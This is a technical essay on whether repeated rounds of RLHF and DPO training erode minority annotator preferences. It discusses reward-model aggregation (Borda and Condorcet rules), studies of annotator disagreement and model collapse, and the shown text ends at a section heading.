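# The Erosion of Rare Preferences over Repeated Rounds of Majority-Weighted Fine-Tuning

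## Preference training in rounds, and what it means for a preference to erode

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict the next word of internet text makes an unreliable assistant, so developers show people several answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. They often repeat this process in rounds, each using answers from the model trained in the previous round.

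People disagree about which answers are better. A training method that gives slightly too much weight to the majority's opinion may do little harm in one round. Over many rounds, depending on the details of the training, it might push a model further and further towards majority taste, until the model no longer produces answers that suit a small group.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Most later preference-training methods descend from InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on answers that contractors had written. For each prompt (a user's question or instruction), a contractor then ranked between four and nine sampled responses, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. About 40 contractors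 worked on the project. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. Where the team measured agreement, two contractors picked the same response about 73% of the time.

These judges, called annotators, can only choose among responses that the model produced. If one response in twenty is blunt, slightly less than 10% of random pairs contain a blunt one, and an annotator who prefers bluntness can't express that preference on the other pairs. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and all of the responses, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

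Nobody can rank every answer a model will ever give, so developers train a second network to predict the annotators' choices. This reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score, $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their scores:

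$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.94 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If 95 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, the best-fitting lead is 2.94. The lead would be the same if all 100 had identical tastes and each chose the wrong response 5% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth.

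In the last step the developers return to the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over the responses to each prompt. They raise the probability of responses that score well. Since the reward model is only an approximation, pushing this too far yields strange text with high scores that no annotator would like. A penalty holds the policy back. It grows with the policy's distance from a fixed copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in InstructGPT was the model fine-tuned on handwritten answers. The full objective is

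$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled responses, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and equals zero when they match. The weight β sets the price of leaving. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model, while a small one lets it chase reward, and can turn a modest majority among annotators into a much larger one in the output. (Halpern and colleagues use the letter for the inverse quantity, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

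Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β times the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and training adjusts the policy directly to raise the score of the response annotators chose relative to the score of the one they rejected.

A round is one cycle of sampling responses, collecting judgments on them and training the model on those judgments. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the comparison and optimisation steps "can be iterated continuously", though most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet been through a round. Lambert counts five RLHF steps in the published account of Meta's Llama 2, and reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds. The usual reason for repeating rounds is that a model learns more from comparisons when the responses come from that model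 or a close relative. Some newer recipes rely less on successive versions, and instead train specialist models in parallel and then merge their skills into one model. Developers also don't disclose what share of the judgments now comes from people rather than other AI systems, so there is no reliable figure for how many rounds of human judgment a current model has been through.

### Erosion and compounding

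A rare preference is a stable preference held by a small share, $q$, of the people whose judgments count. A preference is stable if the same people would choose the same way again. The output share, $a$, is the fraction of a model's responses to a prompt that suit a given group. $a$ can differ widely from $q$. For example, 5% of annotators might like blunt answers while the model gives them 1% of the time, or 20%.

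Erosion is a fall in the minority's output share from round to round. It is compounding when each round's loss is added to, or multiplies, the losses of earlier rounds. Here are four invented minorities, each with an output share of 5% at the start:

| What each round does | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts from the original model and repeats the same loss | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
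| Takes away one percentage point | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | zero after round 5 |
| Takes away a fifth of what is left | 5% | 4% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% | towards zero |
| Takes away half the distance to 3% | 5% | 4% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3% |

All four rows look the same after one round. If an experiment trains a model once and finds a minority at 4% instead of 5%, the result fits every row, including the first, where the share drops once and does not erode. The last row shows that a minority can lose share in every round and still keep some of it.

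Erosion can happen without compounding. Suppose a company restarts from the original model every round, but its annotator pool includes fewer people who prefer blunt answers each time. The share of blunt answers in the model's output then falls from round to round, even though the earlier rounds have no effect on the later ones.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, show how much the starting point of each round can matter. They gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then used DPO over several cycles to favour the latest model's output over the original model's. When each cycle began from the previous cycle's model, the trait could keep growing, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle began from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow, and in the one configuration where it did, growth stopped after the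 second cycle. The experiments involved no annotators with conflicting tastes, so they are evidence about repetition but not direct evidence about minorities. They also count a run as amplification if, at any cycle from the fourth on, the trait score is at least 15 points out of 100 above that of the first model given the trait. An early jump that persisted would meet this criterion, so scores from every cycle are needed to tell a one-time change from a compounding one.

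### Less varied wording, and model collapse

Erosion is easy to confuse with a loss of variety in wording. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) distinguishes content diversity, which is variety in the meaning of a set of answers, from form diversity, which is variety in their wording, and observes that high form diversity with low content diversity is easy to produce. For example, a model could praise a bad business plan gently in a hundred different ways and never call it bad. It could also rely on a few stock phrases and still be blunt one time in twenty.

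Different measures of variety can also change in different directions. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that preference tuning reduced the variety of vocabulary and sentence structure in programming tasks but increased it in creative writing. None of these scores measures the share of responses that suit a minority's preferences. Measuring that share requires knowing what the group prefers and counting the responses that match.

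Model collapse is harder to distinguish from preference erosion, because its symptoms can be identical. The term refers to what happens when models train on text from earlier models, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought it to a wide public in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, some of them in conflict. One is the disappearance of the tails, the rare cases in the original data, which Schaeffer and colleagues note may harm marginalised groups most.

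The cause is different, though, because nobody selects outputs in the basic model of collapse. A model produces a finite sample, some rare items are missing from it by chance, and the next model isn't trained on them. If coin tosses replaced the annotators in a preference round, this kind of loss would continue but the pull towards the majority would stop. In real training the two effects can combine. Once only 0.1% of outputs suit a minority, a batch of 500 responses to a prompt has about a 61% chance of containing none of them, and then no annotator can vote for one. The theorems on endless retraining, covered later, differ a good deal depending on whether anyone selects the outputs.

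### Two minorities of five percent

Suppose 5% of annotators believe that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and they reliably choose responses that agree with them. When a prompt asks why summers are warm, the share of outputs that give this wrong explanation falls from 5% to almost nothing over several rounds. Suppose also that when a prompt asks for an opinion on a business plan, 5% of annotators reliably choose the blunt response ("the rent will sink you") over the encouraging one. The share of blunt outputs then falls by the same amount in each round as the share of wrong explanations did.

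Both cases count as erosion under the definitions above. The first is desirable because training is removing a mistake. In the second, erosion is harmful because people who could use a straight answer stop getting one, while the majority gains little from the last few blunt responses disappearing. The two cases can't be told apart from the comparison data, since both prompts produce a 95 to 5 split and the reward model fits the same lead of 2.94 to each.

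If the definition covered only legitimate preferences, nobody could measure erosion without first settling which preferences are legitimate, and many real disagreements, such as how much to warn about a risky hobby, are less clear-cut than the Earth's orbit. Whether a preference deserves preserving is a separate question from whether it survives, which is a matter of arithmetic and experiment. Ouyang and colleagues were addressing the first question when they wrote that following the average annotator "may not be desirable" and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group most.

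### The argument in four premises

Two recent papers describe problems that sound like erosion, but neither shows that the shortfall for minority preferences grows with each round of training. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) warns of minority preferences being "persistently ignored over time", but it is referring to a single reward model that guides one decision after another without retraining. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the problem "compounds", meaning that one user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style all at once.

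That requires a longer argument. We can treat a round as a rule $f$ that turns the output share before the round into the share after it, so that $a_{t+1}=f(a_t)$. This is a simplification, since training changes far more about a model than one number, but it shows what each premise must establish.

1. Annotators really disagree. If the 5% who chose the blunt answer were merely tired or careless, there is no minority to lose. See "Whether annotator disagreement reflects preferences or noise", which goes through the annotator datasets.

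2. One round gives the minority less than its share. The obvious reading, $f(a)<q$, is too weak. Suppose 5% of annotators like bluntness, the model starts at 1% blunt, and a round lifts it to 3%. The minority still has less than its share, yet its output share has tripled. Erosion needs $f(a)<a$. See "How a reward model combines conflicting judgments" for the scoring step and "How one round of optimisation enlarges a majority" for the policy step.

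3. Each round builds on the last. The input to $f$ has to be the share that the previous round left behind. If every round goes back to the original model and nothing else carries over, the result is the first row of the table. See "What carries over from one round to the next".

4. Nothing restores what was lost. An anchor is anything held fixed across rounds that pulls the model back, such as a permanent reference model or a fixed portion of original data in every round. With a strong enough anchor, $f(a)$ stops falling below $a$ at some positive level, as in the table's last row, and the minority shrinks without vanishing. See "Mathematical models of endless retraining on selected outputs" for the theorems and "What experiments on language models show about repeated training" for the tests.

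The first three premises are enough for a minority to lose ground repeatedly, but it disappears only if the fourth also holds. Two proposed remedies target the second premise. One replaces the single score with a spread of scores ("Reward models that keep disagreement"), and the other imposes a fairness condition on each round separately ("Whether fairness in every round protects minorities in the long run").

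## Whether annotator disagreement reflects preferences or noise

Telling whether a 95 to 5 split reflects real disagreement among annotators requires evidence about who made the judgments, why they made them, and whether they would make them again.

### Telling a preference from a mistake

The most direct way to distinguish preferences from noise is to ask each annotator the same question twice. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare an encouraging response with a blunt one. If 50 of them reliably prefer bluntness, the same 50 will choose the blunt response both times. If all 1,000 prefer encouragement but each chooses the blunt response by mistake 5% of the time, about 50 will choose it each time, but only two or three will choose it twice. These cases can't be distinguished with one judgment per person, however many people are asked.

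Consistency alone doesn't show that an annotator has a preference, because someone who always clicks the left-hand response will also repeat their choices. The evidence is stronger if something about the person or the situation predicts the judgment, as when religious annotators favour religious answers, and if the annotator can give a reason that fits. But people make up reasons after the fact, and age and country may not predict a real preference, such as one for blunt answers. An inconsistent retest doesn't rule out a preference, since someone who picks the blunt answer three times in four still has a weak one.

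### How often annotators disagree, and over what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotators' judgments for two datasets that had previously included only merged judgments. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, marking it as a tie or one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

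A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

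These rates don't settle much by themselves. If every pair had a right answer and each annotator missed it 12% of the time, four annotators would split on about 40% of pairs. So the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories:

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one, or behave like one? | 20% | 22% |
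| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether any physical discipline of a pet is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Attempt a garbled sum, or call it impossible to evaluate | 4% | 4% |
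| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal or another | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | False statements or broken output that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Most of the causes are things on which sensible people differ, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual taste explains most of the disagreement. The categories are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers separately coded fresh samples, they agreed only moderately. A large difference in length between two responses gives annotators something to have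 a preference about, but it doesn't show that an annotator who chose the shorter response would choose it again.

Disagreement is often filtered out before training. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, which removes minority preferences as well as mistakes. Even the full set of judgments has too few annotators per pair to reveal a rare preference on any one pair. Four annotators drawn at random have about a 19% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 5% of the pool, and that person's lone vote can't be distinguished from a mistake.

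### Predicting judgments from the person

PRISM comes closer to testing whether judgments depend on the person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, though for some conversations the team asked them to raise a topic that mattered to them or that divided people where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

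The models' ranking depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Even the most popular model among US participants had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating in an opening turn. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for the whole US sample. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the sample was slightly higher than when the group was representative, but non-white participants were worse off.

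Since participants wrote their own prompts, a group's ratings partly reflect its choice of topics. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. The researchers partly addressed the difference in topics by finding clusters of near-identical prompts, and differences between people persisted within these clusters. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists.

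In other datasets, many people rate the same material. DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by several raters each, along with the raters' demographic details. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that these raters disagreed substantially and that demographic factors systematically predicted the disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Their education and experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed, and predictions improved when a model took account of the individual annotator.

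Group differences can also survive training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of responses to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings then produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 3.4 percentage points. The direction was consistent across seven models, which shouldn't happen if the difference between the groups were pure noise. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal, so demographic labels can't substitute for preferences, and a rare preference may not correspond to any demographic label.

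### Reasons behind the judgments

Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages, using the same instructions and scoring guide. The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight aspects they rated, and worst on suicide and self-harm, where one might expect professional training to help most. Their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, always in the same direction.

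A consistent gap in scores could just mean that one psychiatrist is a harsh marker. This wouldn't matter in a comparison, since someone who takes a point off both responses still prefers the same one. The interviews are more convincing evidence that the psychiatrists had different preferences. One put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the user engaged, and the third paid most attention to cultural context, and each could explain their ratings in these terms. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that careful experts following the same instructions can disagree for reasons that more careful work wouldn't remove.

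Annotators who disagree about which response is best may still find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt and accepting as many responses as they liked. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking one winner would discard a response that most of the judges accepted. This figure is weak evidence of shared approval, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had done so at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The participants' written explanations are stronger evidence. For instance, someone asked when Malaysia became independent could defend 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed.

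### Preferences that the candidates never reveal

Annotator disagreement can overstate the number of real preferences, but it can also understate it, because annotators can only disagree about differences they see. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, the religious annotators pick the secular answer they like best, and the dataset records agreement.

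Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries about their preferences among hand-picked responses to everyday chatbot requests. The responses expressed different values on two scales used in international surveys, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. Participants in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers were nearly always at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

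Developers usually get candidates by sampling a model several times independently. With this method, a set of four responses contained a traditional one only 15% of the time, and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time. Making word choice more random didn't reliably help. The researchers instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming the values. With this method, 60% of sets contained a traditional response and 53% contained a survival response.

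They then checked what a model could learn from each kind of set. An AI judge labelled every comparison according to a single value, such as traditionalism, and the team trained models on the labels. This amounts to a pool of annotators who all want the same thing and hardly ever slip. With ordinary candidates, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value only about as often as chance. With negatively correlated candidates from one model, they won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The same AI judge did the labelling and the grading, so the experiment tests the candidate sets and not human taste, but the conclusion about the sets is hard to avoid. A preference can be stable, and even universal among annotators, and still leave almost no trace in the comparisons. (Narrow candidate sets may also link one round to the next, a matter for "What carries over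 from one round to the next".)

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can look for the same taste across many prompts. For studying rare preferences, this matters more than having ten judgments per prompt, because ten random annotators have only about a 9% chance of including two or more people from a group that makes up 5% of the pool.

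The method has its own bias, since the candidates differ in whatever ways the model associates with "diverse values". They probably include both religious and secular answers to a bereavement, but may not include a blunt verdict on a business plan. Deliberately contrasting answers could also make people look more divided than they are over the answers they normally get.

### The argument that many annotations are not preferences

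Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether annotations express preferences at all before asking how to combine people's preferences. They think research on disagreement has skipped this step.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random. They had no opinion but answered anyway, and such answers became known as non-attitudes. Other people work out a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a treatment with a 90% survival rate attracts them more than one with a 10% mortality rate. Annotators may also read the instructions differently. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another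 consistently takes it to mean comforting. Averaging more judgments doesn't fix any of these problems. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a better statistical model of noise doesn't either, because answers given without an opinion should be discarded and confusing questions should be rewritten.

Their evidence comes from near-duplicate items in PRISM and PluriHarms that the same person had rated twice. They counted a gap of 15 or more points out of 100 as an inconsistency, and found one in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. One PRISM participant saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm score to one request for help in disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards, and zero to another request for much the same thing. The researchers say carelessness doesn't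 fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

The overall rates are less striking than the examples. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed at least a little, and people may have had grounds for rating them differently. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 71% of annotators' ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. This is still a lot of instability, but it is far from random answering.

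They then sorted by hand the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had rated identical responses from the same model inconsistently. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. All the non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and factual questions, and none came from the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative and practical tasks. However, the researchers considered the type of content when classifying, so their method partly produced this pattern. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, they also can't say what share of all annotations reflects no preference.

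The critique weakens the erosion argument most where there was least to protect, such as in disagreements over how to answer "Hi there!". The argument still applies to an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "comforting". Clearer instructions might change this person's choices, but until they do, the choices are stable and training can erode them. Preferences made up on the spot are the difficult case. If most of the 5% who choose the blunt answer do so because of how the question struck them that day, they are not a consistent group, and the stable minority may be much smaller.

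### Whether filtering removes noise or minorities

Dropping inconsistent annotators makes sense if they add only noise. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign of how much unstable judgments distort the labels. The verdicts could equally have changed because the filter removes people with a different view, and the details of the filter suggest that it does this to some extent.

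PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers couldn't filter on retests. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings picked at random}}$$

One annotator might find the whole subject of self-harm dangerous and rate all five prompts about it 90. Another might give 10 to a prompt from someone who wants to know the risks in order to avoid them, and 95 to one from someone who asks for methods. If their ratings vary equally on other subjects, the second annotator gets a much higher inconsistency score, even though each might repeat their own ratings exactly a week later. The formula measures how far a person judges by theme rather than case by case, which is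 arguably a moral outlook.

Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as noise that leans in a permissive direction, but permissive people may instead distinguish more between cases, and the filter removes them for it. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter doesn't single out groups such as women or conservatives. It could still remove people who share a minority opinion but belong to different demographic groups.

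The 18.6% figure appears to add two separate comparisons. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 changed verdict when only the more consistent half of annotators served, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, for a total of 28, or 18.7%. Keeping only the more consistent annotators would then change about 11% of verdicts. PluriHarms also deliberately includes prompts that divide people, and on those a small change in a panel of five can reverse the majority.

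A filter based on real retests would be fairer to minorities, because someone who reliably prefers blunt answers would pass it. Retesting is also the most direct way to test the first premise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it and estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to a project's cost. They point out that the more widely used preference datasets almost never include a second judgment of the same output by the same person.

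### Training on disagreement instead of resolving it

If disagreement were only noise, a majority vote should make better training data than the raw judgments. Ali and colleagues tested this with their toxicity ratings. An average of about three people rated each of 1,761 prompt–response pairs on a five-point scale, and the ratings differed for 85% of pairs. The team prepared the data in five ways, trained seven models on each version with DPO, and had another AI system score the toxicity of the models' responses.

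| How the team handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Kept the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

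The first conclusion looks right, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all, even though an average also hides who disagreed. Both methods preserve how strongly people felt as a group, which a majority vote discards. For example, two ratings of "neutral" and one of "very toxic" average to something worse than neutral, but the majority label is "neutral". In a separate test, a five-point scale also worked better than a yes-or-no one, which fits this explanation. The amount of data may also matter, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but at most 1,761 merged labels, and requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 pairs.

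More importantly, less toxicity is not the same thing as a larger output share for a minority. Suppose that a few raters liked rough language and the rest disliked it. A method that cut toxicity further would then have served the majority better and these raters worse. The experiment shows that discarding disagreement can waste information in one round of training. It didn't measure whether any group's preferred responses survived. (Models that predict disagreement are the subject of "Reward models that keep disagreement".)

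### Following the same annotators across rounds

None of these datasets includes ratings from the same annotators over successive rounds of training. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM within a single month. Ali and colleagues trained models on people's ratings, but an AI system judged the trained models, and the raters never saw the results. To observe erosion directly, a team would have to train a model on a group's judgments, have the same people judge the new model's responses, and repeat.

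Without such data we don't know whether rare preferences last as long as a series of training rounds does. A retest an hour or a week later is weak evidence of what people will prefer after several months. People might get used to their chatbot's encouraging tone and stop missing the blunt one, or get tired of it and want bluntness more. The simple model of a round as a rule $f$ can't represent these shifts, since it treats the minority's share of annotators, $q$, as fixed while the output share changes.

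A decline, if one appeared, would also be hard to interpret. Suppose blunt responses win 5% of comparisons in the first round and 2% in the fourth. The model may have stopped offering blunt responses to people who still want them, the annotators may have changed their minds, or the company may have hired different annotators. Only the first is the loss that the erosion argument describes. A team could distinguish these explanations by keeping the same annotators and including a few old pairs of responses in every round. If the annotators still choose the blunt response in the old pairs but rarely see one in the new pairs, they still have the preference but can rarely express it.

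## How a reward model combines conflicting judgments

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when annotators disagree about it. Fitting the scores to all the annotators' comparisons works like an election, with annotators as voters and responses as candidates. Researchers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to determine whose preferences the scores reflect. If there are only two responses and 95% of annotators prefer one of them, that response gets the higher score. With three or more responses, the scores can differ from what the majority wants, and a small group can have more or less influence than its size suggests.

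### Majority rule and the Borda count

In the 1780s the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda put forward rival ways of extending majority rule beyond two candidates. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. Borda's rule gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking, which amounts to adding up the votes they get in all their head-to-head contests. Dividing by the number of votes cast in those contests gives an average win rate:

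$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \text{ beats } y')\right]$$

Here $P$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the average runs over the candidates that $y$ might face.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which the two rules disagree. Five people name their favourite colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The votes in each contest are:

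| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | | 6 |
| Green | 0 | | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, so it beats both other colours and is the Condorcet winner. Red still has the highest Borda count, because all five people prefer red to green.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training on a mixed population ranks responses by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

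The proof is short. If a response wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the score does. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}\right] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side increases with $r(y)$, and the other scores in it are the same for every response. So the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

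For the five voters, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue, with green set at 0. With these scores, the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% of the voters prefer blue. The prediction is wrong because the same set of scores also has to fit the fact that all five voters prefer red to green.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked that the effect also occurs in a trained language model. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population with these preferences and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. After RLHF, the model answered red with a probability close to 1. When they removed green from the options and repeated the training, the model almost always answered blue.

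### Compromises gain and polarising responses lose

Preference training is therefore strictly majority-weighted only when there are two options. In the colour example, only the 40% minority gets its first choice.

A group of 5% can gain in the same way. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a business plan in a gushing, balanced or blunt way. Of the annotators, 48% rank gushing answers first, balanced second and blunt last, 47% rank them in the reverse order, and 5% rank balanced first and split evenly over the other two. Balanced answers then win 52.5% of their comparisons, against 49.3% for gushing ones and 48.3% for blunt ones, so the rarest first choice gets the highest score. But if 5% of annotators rank blunt answers first and the other 95% rank them last, blunt answers win only 5% of their comparisons and get the lowest score.

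A group's size can matter less than what everyone else thinks of its favourite. The erosion argument's second premise is that one round gives the minority less than its share. This is more plausible when most people dislike the minority's preference than when most people accept it as second best.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation in which a polarising option scored below one that annotators valued less on average. Each option was a number from 0 to 1. Every annotator valued an option below 0.8 at its number. For an option at 0.8 or above, half of the annotators valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero. On average, an option at 0.9 is therefore worth more than one at 0.79. But the learned scores followed the win rates, and the option at 0.9 wins about half of its comparisons while the one at 0.79 wins about 89%.

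According to Halpern and colleagues, a classic objection to Borda's rule is that it can favour bland candidates over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason why chatbots sound like "the safe average", since the training loss would produce the effect even without deliberate safety tuning. This explanation is plausible, but the colour experiment is far from showing that it accounts for the tone of commercial chatbots.

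The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red would fall from seven votes to four, and blue would win with six. Annotators who understood the scoring could do the same to a strong rival of their own favorite.

Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores then follow the Copeland rule instead, which counts how many rivals a candidate beats. Blue beats two colours and red beats one, so blue wins. This restores the majority's choice but discards the size of the majority, so a split of 51 to 49 counts the same as 95 to 5.

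If only one person judges each pair, every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%, so the Borda and Copeland rules coincide. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a 2025 result by Xiao and others that RLHF respects majorities under this condition. But the majority on each pair is then a single annotator, who may disagree with most of the population.

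### The scores depend on which responses annotators compare

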